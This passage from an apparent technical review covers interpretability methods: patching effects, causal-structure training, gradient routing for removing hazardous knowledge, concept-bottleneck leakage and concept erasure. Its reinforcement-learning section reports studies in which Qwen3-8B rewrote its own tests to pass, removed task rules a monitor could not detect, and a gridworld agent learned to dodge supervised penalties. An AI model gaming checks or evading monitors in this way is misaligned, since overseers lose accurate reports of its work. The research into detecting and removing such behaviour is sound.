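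Finding the rule about gender and verbs does no harm, because nobody would propose it. The carry is worrying because the false feature matched a plausible hypothesis. This case is also a reason to be cautious about the higher scores of non-linear methods in the competition based on the MIB benchmark, since more flexible maps have more ways to create false links of this kind.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

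Swapping the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged to be genuine removed 140.7% of the model's preference, while swapping the entire state that contains it removed 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole, and ask whether the excess comes from the network or from the method used to find the direction.

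Suppose the source state differs from the base state by Δ = (1, 1), and the gradient of the output is w = (3, −1). Swapping only the first coordinate changes the output by 3, and swapping only the second changes it by −1. Swapping the whole state changes it by 3 − 1 = 2. Swapping the first coordinate alone has a larger effect than swapping the whole state because it leaves out the change in the second coordinate, which would have lowered the output.

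The effect of swapping along any unit vector d is

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole. This is exact if the output is a linear function of the state and a first-order approximation otherwise. The direction in which the state actually changes, (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of exactly 2. The largest possible effect is

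½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(2 + √10 × √2) ≈ 3.24

and it belongs to the direction halfway between Δ and w. The usual loss for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. It therefore favours directions with larger effects, even if they represent the change in the state less accurately.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no learning and transfers exactly what the network computed at the patched site. They express effects as multiples of T, the change in the log odds of the two answers when the whole input changes from base to source. Whole-state patching at the readout (the last layer's state at the final position) always has an effect of exactly T.

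Researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one-dimensional subspaces at the readout in 14 models, and compared the effect of DAS with T across 1,168 combinations of model and task. When they trained with cross-entropy loss, the effect was significantly above T in 1,103 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. They then trained from the same initial directions to minimise the squared difference between each effect and T. This brought the effect to within 3% of T in the median case, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

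They also tested 78 tasks in six small models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 T).

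Much of the excess inside the networks depended on attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched position than whole-state patching does. Freezing the attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

Changing the objective also helped inside the networks, but only with the right target. When the squared error used T as its target, the learned effect still overshot, because a single site usually carries only part of the total effect. Using the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target brought the learned effect close to that value. Taking the difference between the average states of the two classes, without training, also came close on most tasks.

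A possible objection is that DAS isolates the intended concept, while the whole state also carries something that pushes the output the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement, where the original sentence pairs changed both the noun and its number. With new pairs that changed only the number, the median ratio of the DAS effect to T still ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 across models. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the noun change could not have been offsetting part of the effect of number.

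They recommend a three-step check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Choose the stronger version on training pairs and measure it on test pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
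3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also freeze attention to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. These are some of their results for a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the swap should change the verdict from "great" to "terrible" or back. All effects are multiples of T:

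| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | DAS with attention frozen | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Mostly excess, through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, but not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 | No evidence that the model uses this site |

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can miss a false direction whose effect is the right size. In the toy network with three neurons, patching along v has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so v would pass the check.

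Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only when the swap should produce the source's own answer, which is not the case in many tests of causal abstraction. When researchers swap a city's continent in RAVEL, the city's language should stay the same, so swapping the whole state should fail the test. The higher scores of DAS in such tests therefore don't by themselves show that its scores are inflated.

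### Judging a claimed concept

None of these checks catches every problem, so a researcher who claims to have found a concept needs to combine them:

1. Before searching, write down the causal model and the kinds of input and swap that the claim covers.
2. Start with the simplest map that could work, preferably in the residual stream. Run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, and on a rule that the model should not follow, such as the one linking gender to verb number. If these searches succeed too, a high IIA is weak evidence.
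3. Test the subspace on new names, wordings and tasks without further training.
4. On pairs where the swap should produce the source's answer, compare the effect with whole-state patching, then freeze attention and measure it again.
5. Check where ordinary inputs lie in the subspace. They should already be in the regions that produce their own outputs.
6. Remove the subspace and measure how much worse the model does the task, bearing in mind that other components may compensate.
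7. Report a confidence interval for the IIA or the effect.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) explains why the first and last steps matter. Suppose a test swaps each variable with probability p. At p = 0.1 the test usually changes few variables, while at p = 0.5 it is much harsher, so the two scores support different claims.

The confidence interval also depends on how the researcher decides when to stop. A standard formula shows that 738 random swaps are enough to estimate IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but only if the researcher chose that number in advance. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, and the simplest interval that remains valid in that case is about 11 points on either side after 738 swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, a method that adapts to the variance of the results needed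 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than the simple interval. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match the mixture of swaps they originally specified.

A subspace that fails some of these checks may still be usable if the only aim is to control the model, as long as the control works on new inputs. Relying on such a subspace is riskier when the aim is to remove a harmful behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour might do so through a route that the network doesn't normally use, leaving the original route intact. They studied swaps between inputs and did not test such edits, so it is not yet clear how often this happens.

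## Deciding during training where a concept is stored

A subspace that researchers find after training may control a network's output even if the network doesn't normally use it. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by choosing in advance where to store the concept and training the network to keep it there.

### Training a network to follow a causal model

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned interchange interventions into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher writes a causal model and decides which part of the network should carry each variable. For a variable V and its chosen part Π(V), the loss adds up, over pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

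L(output of the causal model on b with V taken from s, output of the network on b with Π(V) taken from s)

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Distributed alignment search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the right part of the state. IIT fixes the part and changes the weights. The network computed the inserted value from the source input, so the gradient also flows back through the source run, and weights below the swap learn from both runs. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen mapping.

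One of the paper's examples is another two-neuron network that computes "x₁ and x₂" correctly but fails some swaps:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1

Suppose the researcher wants h₁ to carry x₁ and h₂ to carry x₂. Swapping x₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should give "true", but h₁ + h₂ is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail. A single IIT update fixed all six without changing any ordinary answer.

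To see whether the imposed structure helps on new inputs, Geiger and colleagues used pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. They removed every training picture with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and made similar exclusions for the other two positions, then tested the network on the missing placements. The mapping assigned each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer. The results, in per cent, were:

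| Training | Correct answers on new placements | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Standard, plus predicting each digit from its quarter | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| IIT, with swaps only within the same position | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| IIT, with swaps between positions too | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Extra pictures made by swapping quarters | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT with all swaps, plus predicting each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |

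The improvement came from swaps between positions. If a training picture has a 3 at the bottom left, copying its state to the top right trains the network on a placement missing from the training pictures, and the causal model gives the correct answer. Much of the gain therefore comes from extra supervision, which is why making new pictures in the same way worked almost as well.

The two approaches gave different results on a language task in which BERT judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. Extra training data produced perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy, while IIT brought both measures close to 100%. A network can evidently generalise well without following the causal model the researcher had in mind.

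IIT helped less in a task where an agent followed commands in a grid. On new combinations involving size, the share of fully correct action sequences rose from 42% to 66%. On new directions, it rose only from 0% to 0.3%, or to 15% when the network also learned to predict the causal model's variables from the chosen states.

The mapping also has to suit the architecture. In the digit task, IIT worked only when each quarter of the layer lay directly above its own digit, and layers near the output were ineffective. In BERT, the early layers gave worse results.

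*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) applied IIT to predicting blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. The causal model was a simulator of glucose and insulin with 13 variables, and the network had one module for each variable. On 30 virtual patients, IIT lowered the average error at all four prediction times, from 30 to 120 minutes. The gains were modest, and the sample was too small for a significance test. The researchers had removed feedback loops from the simulator to make it fit the network. With the loops restored, none of the four network designs tested improved on every measure at every prediction time.

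### Routing gradients to one part of a network

Few tasks have a causal model that anyone can write down. Gradient routing needs only labels that specify which part of the network each piece of data should train. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, run the network as usual, then multiply the gradient at certain activations by a mask that depends on the label. In code, a layer with activation a and mask m outputs

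m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask has no effect on the network's output at that step. Suppose the gradient at two neurons is (0.4, −0.2). A mask of (1, 0) changes it to (0.4, 0), so the weights leading into the first neuron learn from the example and those leading into the second do not.

The researchers first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of a 32-number code and 5–9 to the second half, with a penalty that kept the code's entries small. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving 0–4 out of the training data would not have had this effect, because an autoencoder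 trained on only five of the digits also reconstructs the other five well.

Researchers routed the gradients for a single word, "California", in a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever "California" was the next token, the gradient in layers 6 to 18 could pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California. The coordinate was also closely aligned with the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed the gradients for those words.

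Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". Once the chosen part of the network has learned something useful from labelled examples, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled ones. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from, so the related knowledge collects in the chosen part too.

If knowledge collects in one place, a developer can delete it. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then removed those neurons. The removal initially damaged the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than on hazardous biology. They repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on web text, then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two examples. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web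 text. The biology loss was still 0.17 higher when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in the biology text.

### Removing knowledge from larger models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of weights instead of activations, which interferes less with the rest of training. They also train on some ordinary text with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models with the same general performance that were trained on filtered data. The method used about 5% more training compute. Further training on biology took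 350 steps to undo the removal, as many as for a strictly filtered model, but only 50 to undo RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each layer a separate small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can then switch modules on for users with a legitimate need. One training run approximated five models trained on differently filtered data, using a fifth of the compute. The approach continued to match filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the results at the largest sizes come from single runs.

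Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. They copy the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then train the copies on hazardous text, and train the originals on ordinary text with the copies switched off. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 points and changed general knowledge scores by less than 3 points.

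Jin and colleagues then clean up what remains with a light version of RMU. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard data, the model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best conventional method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The test favours their method, because their procedure puts the removable experts back for the fine-tuning and takes them out again before release. Someone who fine-tunes the public model won't have those experts to absorb what it relearns.

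### Routing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A developer who penalises bad behaviour only when a supervisor detects it may teach the model to avoid detection. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in a five-by-five grid where an agent was meant to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could only sometimes identify the square the agent reached, and the agent could see which squares were supervised. With ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid supervised ghosts and go to nearby unsupervised ones.

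For gradient routing, the agent had a separate module for each destination. Supervised episodes updated the module for the square the agent had reached, and unsupervised episodes updated the network normally. After training, using only the diamond module beat the alternatives even with 1% supervision. With 5% supervision, it performed about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, earning a high reward in ways the developer did not intend. Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an expression equal to a target. It also had to write the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or changing the problem. A monitor detected only the first of these.

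The GRAFT method adds two sets of neurons to each MLP layer and freezes the original model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the "forget" neurons, at double strength, while all other attempts update both sets. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for evading it. The model also does some training with the forget neurons switched off, on programming problems that offer no way to cheat. Deleting the forget neurons gives the final model.

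Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from substituting tests, but it then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts, a change the monitor could not detect. During GRAFT training, the model substituted tests in up to 38% of attempts. After the neurons were deleted, it hardly cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training on a version of the task that ruled out cheating. With the same neurons but no routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

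GRAFT had no undetected cheating to remove here, because the model never learned any. Substituting the test already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding another trick. Toy experiments with a much smaller model are more informative. In some of these, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and GRAFT still reduced it.

The largest test trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. On 99 new tasks with a prompt that told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and one with the extra neurons but no routing cheated on about 80%. Without that prompt, most of the models rarely cheated, and the one without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. The researchers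 did only one training run per method.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) is more restrictive, requiring the network to predict a list of named concepts first and then predict the answer from them. In one task, the network identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. A user can inspect the predicted attributes, correct one and get a new answer.

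Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the part that predicts concepts and the part that predicts the answer:

- independently, with the answer part learning from the true concepts
- in sequence, with the answer part learning from the predicted concepts
- jointly, by minimising λ × concept loss + answer loss

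A small λ lets the network sacrifice some accuracy on the concepts to get better answers.

The predicted concepts are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.91 for ducks on land and 0.99 for ducks on water. Both values mean yes, but the difference between them also reveals whether the background is land or water, which is an example of leakage. In Parisini and colleagues' formal definition, a concept leaks information about the task if its predicted value has more mutual information with the answer than its true value does.

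*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was an early report of leakage in jointly trained models. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that natural remedies do not fully prevent it. In their best-known demonstration, described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model told odd digits from even ones with high accuracy using concepts that should have been uninformative. Parisini and colleagues trained models to compute "c₁ or c₂" from two concepts. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of predicted c₁ values looked more like that of the answer than that of c₁ itself.

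Leakage undermines the main benefit of a bottleneck. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a concept can make the answer less accurate, because the correction also erases the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the named concepts covers, so the value for "tumour grade" may also encode the spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change what the model infers about the spread.

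Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and training the two parts independently prevents this kind of leakage. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the model then lacks information it needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some designs include a path around the bottleneck, and that closing it can make them much less accurate. A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts from its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no measured leakage predicted the answer from the image instead.

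A bottleneck also doesn't prevent a network from using a concept that is on the list but shouldn't affect the answer. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested models on waterbirds and landbirds, using concepts for both the bird and the background, and the models relied on the background. Retraining a linear bottleneck model with only the bird concepts improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups by about 13 percentage points.

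### When the labels are incomplete or wrong

These methods ask for different things in advance, and errors in what the developer supplies affect them differently:

| Method | What the developer must supply | Effect of gaps or errors |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | A causal model, and a place for each variable | The network learns the wrong structure |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the data, and a place for what it teaches | Absorption can make up for missing labels, but useful knowledge may be deleted too |
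| Concept bottleneck | A complete list of concepts, with labels for each training example | Other information leaks in, or accuracy falls |

Esponera and Cinà point out that IIT will align the network with a mistaken causal model just as it would with a correct one.

Gradient routing is the method least affected by missing labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, their model performed on the removed topics like an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. The figure for filtering, which had let the unlabelled half through, was 85%. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

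Absorption seems to require the reserved part to be active on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues found no sign of absorption in a design where only one module per layer ran at a time. But a reserved part that is active on all data can also learn skills the developer wants to keep, which may be why GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. GRAFT also fails if what the forget neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't generalise to undetected cheating.

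IIT produced the clearest changes in behaviour on new kinds of input. These appeared on the digit placements and some of the new commands, where the causal model could supply correct answers for cases missing from the data. Gradient routing changed what agents did where supervision was absent, and made removed knowledge harder to relearn. Most of these tests used the same kinds of task as training, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations.

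Like the split autoencoder, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* shows only that training can determine where information is stored. It describes a small network trained to compress and reconstruct colours. One penalty pulled colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point, and another encouraged bright colours to lie in a plane. Red ended up where the researchers wanted it, even though pure red received its label only half the time, and the other hues formed a colour wheel around the plane. They did not test whether suppressing the direction representing red would stop the network from producing red, leaving that for later work.

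## Removing a cue the model should not use

Gradient routing and concept bottlenecks require a developer to act before or during training. Often, though, someone discovers only after training that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, such as the background in pictures of birds. One remedy is to erase the cue from the classifier's internal states, which requires examples labelled for the cue. Another method, SHIFT, relies instead on a person to recognise the cue among the features the classifier uses.

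### Erasing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). They wanted to change a network's states so that no linear classifier could predict a concept, such as gender, better than by always guessing the most common class. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the states. Its weights form a vector w.
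2. Replace each state x with x − (w · x)w/‖w‖², so that this classifier gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the new states, and stop if it does no better than guessing.

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because others also carry some information about the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the removal for 35 rounds on word vectors with strong masculine or feminine associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy.

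When a concept has two values, each round of iterative nullspace projection removes one dimension, along with any other information that dimension carries. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-chosen projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the rest of the embedding space less.

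### What a projection takes with it

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the people in the data are women, 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are professors.

The first INLP classifier predicts gender from the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves profession, which still predicts gender 80% of the time. The second round therefore removes profession as well, and every state becomes (0, 0).

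Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the concept or, equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss.

The proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average state. With a convex loss, replacing the scores in a group by their average never increases the expected loss. If all the groups have the same average state, this replacement gives every example the same score, so the classifier cannot do better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

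Many transformations satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by mean squared distance. Write μ for the average state, Σ for the covariance matrix of the states and c for the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the concept. For a concept with two values, and assuming Σ has an inverse,

new state = x − c × (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

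In the example, μ = (0, 0), c = (0.6, 1) and Σ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]], so Σ⁻¹c = (0, 1) and the fraction is simply the gender coordinate. LEACE therefore turns the state (p, g) into (p − 0.6g, 0):

| Group | Share of the data | Original state | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
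| Female professors | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male professors | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

The average is now zero for women (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6) and for men. An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes c would also equalise the averages, but its mean squared change is 1.53, compared with 1.36 for LEACE. The two methods give the same result when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a concept out of a model is a special case of LEACE for standardised data.

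LEACE has also removed some information about profession. Female nurses and male professors, who together make up 80% of the data, were 2 units apart on the first coordinate and are now 0.8 apart.

Gender hasn't disappeared either. Among nurses, the men are at 1.6 and the women at 0.4. A rule that labels every positive state "woman" would be right 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than accuracy. The rule's errors lie four times as far from zero as its correct answers, so a classifier trained with cross-entropy would give the coordinate no weight.

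If every nurse were a woman and every professor a man, gender and profession would have the same covariance with the states, and LEACE would erase both.

### Erasure in real classifiers

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the last layer of BERT, then predicted people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap in how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the states with gender removed, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The two-dimensional example suggests that both rose because a new classifier can use differences between men and women within a profession.

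*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. When the task and the cue are associated, any transformation that equalises the cue's averages both across the whole dataset and within each task class also removes all linear information about the task. The paper's alternative equalises the averages only within each class. In the example, it would leave one point for nurses and one for professors, so the state would reveal gender only through profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had recognised the same problem and trained some of their INLP classifiers on one profession at a time.

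He and colleagues tested their version on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition and which classifiers are known to exploit. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version kept this leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's and recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

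Erasure can also be worse than retraining. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared the two on classifiers that detect toxic comments, where mentions of a demographic group act as a spurious cue. With BERT, erasure using LEACE raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 65.4%, while retraining only the last layer, on data that balanced the cues across the labels, raised it to 71.8%. Neither method worked for BERT on a task about whether one sentence implies another. LEACE lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and retraining the last layer lowered it by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

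Before removing a cue, it is worth checking whether the classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspected cue while preserving the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. One such cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence paired with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times as high when this cue was present, but neither BERT nor the related model RoBERTa relied on it.

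### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure in an early layer may not be enough, because the non-linear layers above may still recover the concept, just as the small neural network recovered gender after INLP. Even perfect statistical independence between a state and a concept doesn't rule out recovery. In an example from He and colleagues, a state records only whether two random bits differ. Nobody can infer the second bit from the state alone, but anyone who also knows the first bit can work it out exactly.

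*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to move each state. This targets non-linear traces of the cue, but a different classifier might still find some. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the states is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

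One experiment applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to states that the earlier erasers had already changed. Removing information about parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently depended on the linearly encoded information, at least for a concept as broad as part of speech.

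A network may also carry readable information that it hardly uses. In BERT, linear classifiers read parts of speech best from earlier layers, but erasing this information with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11. With INLP, another erasure method, the damage was greatest at layer 6. However, INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so much of its effect may have come from losing other information.

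### SHIFT: letting a person choose what to remove

All these erasers need examples that separate the cue from the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for cases where no such labels exist. It works on the features found by sparse autoencoders and has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier depends on each feature. If a feature has activation a and the loss is m, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by roughly −a × ∂m/∂a. Averaging the gradient over several values between a and zero gives a better estimate. Keep the features with the largest effects.
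2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each of these features and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

The gradient makes the first step practical because one backward pass gives estimates for many features at once. Without it, the researchers would have to run the model again for every feature.

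### The profession classifier

To test SHIFT, Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were male and all the nurses were female, so gender perfectly predicted profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that used only gender would get half of them right.

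The researchers found 67 influential features in Pythia and judged 55 of them irrelevant. In Gemma, they found 46 and judged 43 irrelevant. The irrelevant features included some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

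| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
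| Remove neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Remove features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no female professors or male nurses. Removing random features had no effect. Removing neurons instead of features worked poorly, apparently because the neurons that carried gender also helped to identify the profession.

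Retraining mattered most for Gemma. SHIFT alone removed the dependence on gender but left accuracy at 76.0%, well below the concept bottleneck's 90.2%. The concept bottleneck classified each biography by its similarity to a set of named concepts. Retraining brought back almost no gender information, but it changed only the linear classifier on top of the model. Training the whole network might let it use gender again without the missing features.

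The test also made the features easier for people to judge. Gender is easy to recognise, and the researchers knew which cue to look for because they had planted it themselves. A stronger test would use a subtler cue and judges who did not know what it was.

### Missing and misnamed features

SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoder has captured. The autoencoder reconstructs each activation imperfectly, and SHIFT leaves the error in place, along with any information about gender it contains.

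Concepts can also be spread across many features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one to some inputs. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest because other features respond to them instead. Removing this feature would leave the concept intact for the remaining 5%. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

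A wrong description can mislead the person judging a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even a relevant feature with a correct label can generalise badly. One feature for "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The score is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

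### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

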